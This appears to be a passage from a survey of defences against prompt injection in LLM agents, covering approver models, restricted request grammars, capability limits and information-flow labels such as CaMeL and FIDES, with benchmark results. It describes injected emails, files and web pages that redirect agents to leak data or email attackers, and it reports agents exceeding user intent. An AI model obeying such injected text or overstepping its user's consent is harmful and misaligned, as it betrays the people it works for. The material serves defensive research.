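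Even with this restricted view, Anthropic's approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A trusted card can show what an action will do, but the approver still has to decide whether the user's request permits it.

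OpenAI gives its approver more to read. According to *Auto-review*, the documentation for this feature of its coding agent, the approver receives the exact request along with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's private reasoning. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the approver refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. These results can't show whether giving the approver more information works better, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different models and test cases.

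If OpenAI's approver refuses an action, the user can override the decision for one retry of that exact action. The software then adds a marker with developer-level authority to the conversation, and the approver reviews the action again. It can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of decision. Limiting the override to one specific action matches what Kodathala and colleagues recommend, but the override reaches the approver as a marker in its input. ASU's gateway checks a signature instead, so no model has to judge whether the approval is genuine.

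## A separate, restricted syntax for requests

Weng's prototype could explain few ordinary shell commands, because a command can do almost anything. An intent syntax avoids much of this difficulty by giving the model a small formal language with a fixed list of actions. Each action has a few fields, and each field has a type, such as a number, a choice from a list or a piece of text. The model has no field in which to write a role, authority or approval. The harness adds that information from its own records.

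### A grammar for the inbox assistant

A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings, and a string is valid only if the rules can produce it. The inbox assistant could manage with seven rules:

```
request → open | reply | ask | stop
open    → "open" message
reply   → "reply" message text
ask     → "ask" text
stop    → "stop"
message → "m1" | "m2" | ... | "m20"
text    → a quoted string of up to 2,000 characters
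```

The vertical bar means "or". The harness labels the twenty newest emails m1 to m20. "Ask" puts a question to the user, and "stop" ends the task.

Suppose m1 comes from a supplier who wants to move a meeting to Thursday. The assistant has already opened the email, and now it writes:

```
reply m1 "Thursday at two works for us."
```

The parser compares this with the grammar and finds a permitted action, a valid label and a text of acceptable length. If any part had failed, nothing would run. The harness then builds the full record of the request:

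| Field | Value | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Action | reply | Model |
| Message | m1 | Model |
| Text | "Thursday at two works for us." | Model |
| Recipient | the address stored with m1 | Harness |
| Requesting agent | inbox assistant | Harness |
| User and session | the current ones | Harness |
| Approval | none so far | Harness |

Next, the harness runs a policy, an ordinary program containing the operator's rules, to check whether the action is allowed. One rule might require approval for any reply to an address outside the company. The supplier's address is outside and the approval field is empty, so the harness pauses and shows the user a card built from the record. When the user clicks "Send", the harness stores that event and runs the policy again. The request now passes, so the harness sends the email and adds a short result to the conversation.

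The policy's decision can be simple. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that pass work to one another, permits an action only if the requesting agent holds a permission that covers the action's purpose and lists its operation, data and destination. Every earlier permission from which this one derives must also still be active. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also limits how long a permission lasts and how many calls it covers, and lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal to expose agents that probe for gaps.

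### Valid requests that are still wrong

If the assistant adds the word "approved" after the closing quotation mark, the parser rejects the request. If it writes "the user has approved this" inside the quotation marks, the supplier receives an odd sentence, but the text has no effect on the policy's decision. The assistant can't add a blind copy, attach a file or type an address, because the grammar has no rule for any of these.

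Email agents often have looser actions. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant whose forwarding action takes an email's number and any address. An injected email tells it to send the whole inbox to an attacker, and it starts forwarding messages one by one. The seven rules above can't express any request to forward an email, whether malicious or legitimate. A developer could add a forwarding action that accepts only the user's saved contacts. The model then couldn't write the attacker's address in a request, but it could still choose the wrong contact.

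The seven rules don't prevent wrong requests. If the assistant writes "m2" instead of "m1", it may send one supplier's prices to another. The request is still valid, so only a policy or a person who knows the task can stop it.

The text field is a larger gap because it accepts almost anything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a malicious email could make an assistant hide private information in its reply using invisible characters. The reply could also contain instructions aimed at other people's assistants. The request also goes back into the inbox assistant's own input, where the model may later believe the false sentence about approval.

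### Systems that treat requests as proposals

Several systems from 2026 apply the same division between what a model requests and what software has established. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a programming language in which a program can only request that an email be sent, specifying the recipient, subject and body. A separate interpreter compares the request with the program's permissions, records its decision, and either sends the email or returns a refusal. In *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), agents can propose actions and ask to finish a task, but the software marks a requirement as met only on evidence from trusted checks, not on an agent's claim that the work is complete.

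Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested this approach on coding agents. Their system, CapScope, stores permissions outside the model's input. Each permission has an effect e (read, write or execute) and a condition φ on the arguments. It covers a tool call when

effect(tool) = e and φ(arguments) is true

For example, a permission might cover writing to any file inside one folder. Before the agent reads any project files, a separate model call is given only the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed limit. Each subagent then receives only the permissions within that limit that its job requires.

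Suppose a test prints an official-looking notice telling the agent to replace a signing key with an attacker's. The subagent that runs the tests may follow the notice and request the edit, but the harness refuses because that subagent has permission only to run tests. If all the subagents shared one set of permissions for the task, the harness would have allowed the edit, because another subagent needs to change source code.

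Bouras and colleagues tested agents on five repair tasks with injections in five places, such as code comments and test output. The injected action ran in 33 to 47 of 75 attempts under three looser arrangements, and in 3 of 75 under CapScope. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 without it, so the restriction had little effect on completion in these tasks. CapScope can't stop an injection from misusing a permission the agent has. An approved test command can also run malicious code from the project, so the agent still needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running programs can reach.

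The wrong-recipient problem needs a stricter rule about individual fields. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system in which each field may take its value from only one kind of source. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the tables and the text of the issue, but only the user's request may supply the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository, a model may propose it, but the checker refuses because it finds no matching words in the user's request.

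Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. These results are preliminary, and the team has not yet measured how IntentCap performs against attackers who adapt to it.

There is less evidence about what typed requests achieve by themselves. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that accepts requests with a fixed list of operations, full file paths and typed arguments, so the policy never has to interpret shell commands. In a version that accepted only these requests, 4 of 18 attacks succeeded (22.2%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

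Jing also found that the first version of the system checked a request but not the contents of the file it named, so an attacker could replace the file after approval. In two of seven tests, this led to the deletion of a decoy file. The corrected version checks the file's exact contents again before running anything.

### Enforcing the grammar while the model writes

Developers can let the model write freely and reject anything invalid, or they can prevent invalid output with *constrained decoding*. At each step, the software tracks the model's position in the grammar and applies a token mask, which sets the probability of every token that can't come next to zero. After "reply", for example, the grammar allows only the labels m1 to m20, so the assistant can't write an outside address. Inside the quoted text, the grammar allows nearly every ordinary token.

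Instead, *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a planning system, checks the output after the model writes it. The model must write one line with the name of an action from a menu. If the line doesn't match exactly, the software asks once more. If the second attempt also fails, the software uses a safe default, such as listening for more information. It also records how often it uses the default.

Checking requests afterwards works with any model, even one whose provider offers no control over token choice, but it may require several attempts. Constrained decoding prevents malformed requests altogether, but it can turn an invalid request into a valid one that the model was unlikely to write.

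If an injection has led the assistant to try to email an attacker, the model might start with "reply" 90% of the time and "stop" 10% of the time. After "reply", it might write the attacker's address 99% of the time and m1 1% of the time, treating each as a single token for simplicity. A parser that checks the finished output rejects 89.1% of outputs, and a reply to m1 gets through 0.9% of the time. With constrained decoding, the mask removes the address after the model has already written "reply", which leaves only m1, so the assistant replies to m1 90% of the time.

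*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes the general problem that token masks remove immediate errors but don't account for where the remaining options lead. The ideal method would preserve the model's relative probabilities for complete valid requests. In the example, it would choose "stop" about 92% of the time. Doing this exactly is impractical, so researchers use approximations.

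The harness has to parse and check requests under either method, because a mask can't determine whether an action is authorised. A refused request is also useful evidence that something may have gone wrong, and constrained decoding removes some of that evidence.

### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

A narrow syntax would not be worth using if it made the model worse at deciding what to request. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found signs of this in five models of the time. On grade-school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in free text, 65% when asked to answer in JSON, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. However, formats often helped with classification, where the model only had to choose from a list.

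Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. With JSON mode on, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help.

In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt disputed the results on behalf of .txt, a company that develops software for structured output, arguing that the prompts weren't comparable. One told the model to use a tool without naming it or mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts, retested Llama 3 8B, and found that structured output did slightly better on all three reasoning tasks, including 77% against 73% on the last-letter task. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but later measurements support the objection about prompts.

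Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Constrained decoding also raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92%.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked to use a format. But when a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem. It didn't do this with JSON.

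The newest measurements are more favourable to constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared constrained with unconstrained output from eleven open models, using the same prompt and required format for both. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter task.

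They also prove that a mask can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the grammar allows that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. If the model would write the correct answer Y with probability P(Y), the mask changes this to

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability.

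This result is less reassuring for an agent than for a maths test, where a malformed answer and a wrong answer both score zero. An agent's malformed request does nothing, but a wrong request that is valid may run. In the example of the hijacked assistant, the probability of the correct output, "stop", stays at 10%, as the proof guarantees, but the probability of an unwanted reply to m1 rises from 0.9% to 90%.

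Some evidence still suggests that a restricted syntax can make reasoning worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a format can take up much of a very small model's capacity and produce wrong answers in valid form. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model that had to correct its own work scored 50% in free text and 38% under constrained decoding, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

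Most of these findings suggest letting the model reason before the grammar applies. When Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. An earlier method by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) needs only one response. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the grammar applies from there. In the later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

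The inbox assistant could work the same way, reasoning in ordinary text and switching to the grammar for its request. The harness would ignore the reasoning when checking whether the request may run. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to tool calls, which they didn't test, so how much an intent syntax would reduce performance remains uncertain. Choosing between "reply" and "ask" is at least closer to classification than to writing a proof in JSON.

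### Choosing actions before reading the email

A restricted syntax limits which actions a stranger's email can cause. Developers can go further by having the model choose its actions before it reads the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

In the *action-selector pattern*, the model translates the user's request into an action from a fixed list and never receives the result, so text in the result can't influence the model. A shop's chatbot might find a customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The drawback is that the model can't use what the action finds. An inbox assistant built this way could open an email for its user but couldn't summarise or answer it.

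The *plan-then-execute pattern* lets the model see results only after it has committed to a list of actions. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add an action or change the recipient, since the plan already fixes both, but it can still change the body of the email. If the recipients depend on data, as in a request to notify the user's regular collaborators, an injection might also influence who receives the message.

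A fixed list of actions can also be more dangerous than it looks. An assistant that plans only to find and move files could still follow an injected instruction to find private files and move them to a public folder.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think email assistants would lose little by planning first, because a stranger's text should rarely determine which actions they take. That seems right for sending a schedule, but it is less convincing when the user says "deal with the newest message", since the right action depends on what the message contains. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out a similar difficulty in software development, where a coding agent has to inspect results and revise its approach repeatedly. More flexible versions exist, such as CaMeL, in which the model writes its plan as a program, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not measure experimentally what agents lose under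 any of the patterns.

### Passing on numbers and choices instead of text

Jacob and colleagues let untrusted information influence an agent's actions, but only in a form that can't contain a written instruction. They build on Willison's *dual LLM pattern*, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't take actions, and a privileged model takes actions without seeing that text. In Willison's version, the privileged model can move the quarantined model's output around but can't read it, so it can't base any decision on the contents.

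Jacob and colleagues also let the quarantined model send the privileged one whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote. Free text must stay in the envelope. Like the inbox assistant's grammar, this replaces open text with typed fields, but it restricts what the acting model reads rather than what it writes.

They built three agents this way. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the medians and the number of reviews. For a meeting scheduler, the quarantined model reads the other person's emails and passes on the proposed times, chosen from a fixed set of slots. The topic and any video link go into the calendar unread. For a coding agent, the quarantined model reads a bug report and sends only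 a file number and the lines that seem to contain the bug.

| Agent | Tasks completed: ordinary design | Tasks completed: restricted types | Attack success: ordinary design | Attack success: restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduler | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the attacks were written instructions and the privileged model never received them. False information can still get through. A dishonest reviewer can make the quarantined model report a high score, and the median helps only if most reviews are genuine. An agent that trades shares based on social media opinions would still be vulnerable to a flood of fake posts.

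Restricting the types did not measurably hurt the shopping agent or the scheduler, because they needed little more than a few numbers or time slots. The bug-fixing agent lost more than two thirds of its successes. Its privileged model received the bug's probable location but not the user's complaint, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to that missing context. CapScope's agents could still read untrusted text directly, within the limits of their permissions. They completed about as many repairs as less restricted agents, although CapScope's agents were tested on different and far fewer tasks. Their direct access to untrusted text meant that an injection could still mislead them into any action their permissions allowed.

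## Tracking where each value came from

Permissions and types limit what an agent can request, but they don't show where a value in the request came from. If the inbox assistant may write to any address, a request to email Bob looks the same whether the user typed the address or it came from a hostile email. The harness can tell the two apart only if it has tracked the address from its source to the request. Several designs do this by running the agent's steps in ordinary software that records the origin of every value.

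### Two models and a controller

These designs grew out of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In this pattern, the privileged model plans and uses tools, the quarantined model reads untrusted text, and an ordinary program called the *controller* passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the newest email. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then sends a request to summarize $VAR1, so the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model writes a reply containing $VAR2, and the controller replaces $VAR2 with the summary when it displays the reply.

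Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request.

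In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the name and address, and hidden text in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

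### CaMeL's plan and its labels

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues propose CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which keeps the two models and attaches a label to every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the newest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

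The privileged model begins by turning this request into a short program, before any model reads the email. CaMeL uses a restricted subset of Python for these programs because language models already write Python well. A simplified version of the plan would be:

```
mail    = newest_email()
address = ask_reader("Bob's address?", mail, EmailAddress)
send(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting.")
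```

The second line calls the quarantined model and accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.

CaMeL then runs the program in its own interpreter, which carries out one operation at a time and keeps track of which values each new value derives from. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label on a value records its sources and the people who may read it. If the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipient, the labels in this example are:

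| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | The inbox and the email's sender | The user and the sender |
| `address` | The quarantined model, working from `mail` | The user and the sender |
| Subject and body | The plan, based on the user's request | Anyone |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call, with a reason. In this example, the policy always lets the assistant fetch an email but lets it send one only to a trusted recipient. The address came from an email, so it doesn't automatically count as trusted. If it matches an address the user already trusts, the assistant sends the reminder. Otherwise, the software can ask the user for approval.

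Suppose the email contains hidden text that makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The address is well formed, so it passes the type check, and the plan hasn't changed. But the label still traces the address to the email, so the policy stops the reminder. It would also have stopped a reminder to a genuine but unfamiliar address, because it doesn't check for attacks. If the user had typed Bob's address in the request, the plan would have contained the address with the user as its source, and the policy could have let the reminder through without asking the user.

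The split between models also improves privacy. The privileged model is given only the user's request, so the company that runs it never receives the emails. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller model could do it on the user's own computer.

Python makes it harder to prove in advance what a plan will do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as dynamic typing, in which a value's type is known only when the program runs, make it hard to guarantee how information will flow.

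### How labels combine in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Each value has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent derives a new value z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

integrity(z) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, otherwise untrusted

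readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people on both lists. Costa and colleagues write the two rules as one, ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y, where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both originals.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the reader rule to an inbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the readers would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply on its own. In this example, the rule prevents an accidental leak rather than an attack.

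FIDES has two basic policies. An action with serious consequences may run only if trusted information led to it, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can require either or both, and they can apply the first to only some of an action's arguments. For example, a policy might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

Software can't tell which parts of the input a language model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the conversation. If the planner read one stranger's email, all its later requests would count as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES checks each part of a tool result before the planner sees it. If a part's label is stricter than the conversation's, FIDES replaces that part with a variable name, as Willison's controller does, and leaves the rest visible. For example, the planner might see when an email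 arrived but not what it says.

A CaMeL planner writes the whole plan in advance, but a FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and can react to what it sees. It can also read a variable's contents. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and tools that require trusted input stop working.

The planner often needs only a small part of the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the three newest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner has the quarantined model check for a request and reads only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES records each value's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email while refusing free text. A hostile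 email can still cause the assistant to add a false meeting, but it can't make the planner do something else.

### Completed tasks and stopped attacks

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. AgentDojo counted two successful attacks, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, a case that CaMeL's designers exclude. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as obedience to the attack.

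Other teams have found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, which lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, completed 59, though CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The results probably depend on the model and the policies as well as on CaMeL's design, and an adapter can also cause failures.

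*The LLMbda Calculus* also tested CaMeL with its policies switched off. With one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded, so separating the two models gives little protection against some attacks unless something also checks the values. In two other trials, the separation itself failed. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a plan with an option for every tool, so the file's text could determine which tools ran.

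Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without an attack and how many attacks succeeded in separate runs. The attack counts exclude cases the team judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
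| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the ordinary agent completed 84%, and FIDES with policy checks completed 50%. Adding the same policies to the ordinary agent lowered its average to 42%, so hiding untrusted text recovered some of the loss. FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the variables. Some failures are intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid. Costa and colleagues didn't measure the added time or tokens, but they note that each question to the quarantined model adds to both.

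Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this kind of comparison is unfair to FIDES. The ordinary agent in the table never has to ask permission, but many real agents ask a person before every action with serious consequences. The team therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

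| Agent | Tasks completed with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels, asking only when a policy fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia is the team's improved version of FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that follows the policies. When both systems used the newer o4-mini and could request approval without limit, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals.

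By this measure, labels increase what an agent can do alone in services that would otherwise ask for approval constantly. Someone who runs an agent with its permission prompts turned off, as Dwyer did, would still see it complete fewer tasks with labels.

All of these tests used attacks from existing benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that earlier defences, based on training models or detecting attacks, also did well on fixed tests, but when researchers adapted their attacks to twelve defences, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty's team ran an adaptive test on Progent, a system that checks tool calls against fixed rules. Progent lowered the average attack success rate on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed for Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging for checks outside the model in general, but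 it comes from one hand-written attack on one weak model, and the test didn't cover the labels in CaMeL or FIDES.

### When the next step depends on the email

When a user says "deal with the newest message", CaMeL has little information to plan with. The privileged model can write branches into the program, such as one for an invitation and one for an invoice, and let the quarantined model's answer select between them. But it has to write a branch for every case before the quarantined model reads the email.

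*DRIFT* (2025) picked out six AgentDojo tasks that are open-ended in this way, and CaMeL completed none of them. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks of this kind, found that nearly all defences that do well on older benchmarks struggle. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites *AgentDyn*'s result for CaMeL, which completed no tasks and let no attacks succeed with any model. The work needed to set CaMeL up may partly explain this result. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on *AgentDyn* because each group of tasks would have needed extensive policies.

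Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face an extreme form of the problem, because almost anything might appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write far more branches. An average CaMeL plan for AgentDojo has about 52 lines and 4 branches, while the plans in this paper averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. About half the steps were fallbacks that the agent never used in a given run. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, so planning in advance is possible even here, but with a considerable loss of performance.

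Prudentia has another way to handle such tasks. Suppose an email contains ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner simply opens the email, the user has to approve all ten actions. Instead, the planner can ask the user to *endorse* the email, which relabels it as trusted, and then complete the whole list without asking again.

This saves nine interruptions but relies on the user to notice anything wrong with the email. If the user overlooked a hidden instruction, it would become trusted along with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop actions caused by an injection, and they leave the design of the approval prompts to later work. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a dangerous command that was in plain view, which suggests this assumption is too optimistic.

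### Writing the policies and the first labels

Debenedetti and colleagues concede that CaMeL's users have to specify and maintain security policies. This worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and still doesn't fully understand Amazon's system for managing permissions. Policies that are too strict would also bring back the constant approval prompts that people stop reading.

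CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or hand off every incident before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the agent could take. A *model checker*, a program that tests such maps against logical rules, then looks for a path that breaks a rule.

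For example, a rule might forbid the agent from disconnecting a computer from the network until the incident team agrees. If the plan has no step for getting that agreement, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model the path that breaks the rule, and the model can add the step. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

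The interpreter can track an address perfectly and still reach the wrong decision if the address was labeled incorrectly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues consider this initial labeling neglected, even though all these systems depend on it. Most of the systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, including any hostile text the user has pasted in.

Developers can make similar mistakes. Microsoft's version of FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, as Microsoft acknowledges in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If the inbox assistant's developer forgot to label the tool that opens emails, a stranger's text would pass every check. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead.

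### Permitted fields and indirect influence

Even with correct labels and policies, an attacker can put false content where the policy allows untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a coworker. Costa and colleagues point out that an attacker could write an instruction in one of the emails for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES would send the empty message because the user chose the recipient. A stricter policy could also require a trusted message body, but then the assistant could never send a summary of a stranger's email.

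False content can also decide which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. Websites often show cookie notices, so a plan for a browsing agent includes a step for closing them. The team made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent, still following its plan, clicked on it and opened the attacker's site. The team used no policies on values, because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning that a policy could be written to check.

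FIDES tracks data that moves from one value to another, but it doesn't prevent people from inferring information from the agent's choices. If the agent accepts a stranger's invitation only when the user's private calendar is free, an acceptance reveals that the user is free without copying anything from the calendar. Costa and colleagues chose not to block this because that would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

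Labels can also disappear when an agent saves something from a hostile email to a file that a later session reads. *Kairos* (2026) deals with this by attaching the combined labels of everything the agent has already read to any place it then writes to. In *Kairos*, nothing the agent writes can count as evidence that a value came from a legitimate source.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tried to measure how much of this influence FIDES misses, using 400 scenarios in which untrusted data affected an agent's action directly, through its decisions, or after a delay. It scored each system with F1, which combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct, with a maximum of 1. FIDES scored 0.522, and NeuroTaint, the paper's own system, scored 0.928. The benchmark favours NeuroTaint because it was built around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint is designed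 to detect. NeuroTaint examines records after the agent has finished, so it can explain an attack but not stop one.

### Early deployments

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. Anyone can write a public report, so FIDES treats the text as untrusted and blocks the agent from using the tool that changes files while that text is in its conversation. If a report leads the agent to open a private file, FIDES also treats the conversation as private and blocks the agent from posting a public comment. In both cases, the developer can have the software ask a person instead of refusing.

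By default, the framework hides untrusted text from the main model. If the developer turns this off, one public bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted, unless the developer explicitly removes the text. Microsoft is considering finer-grained rules.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to the software that connects agents to the site. The software labels text from public projects as public and untrusted, and text from private projects as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for these labels, but it enforces policies for only some of GitHub's tools.

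Google has borrowed less from CaMeL. It added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to Chrome's browsing agents, and says the design was partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. The critic checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal. Google explains that the critic receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. But the main planning model still reads those pages, and the critic judges whether an action seems appropriate without tracing where the action's values came from.
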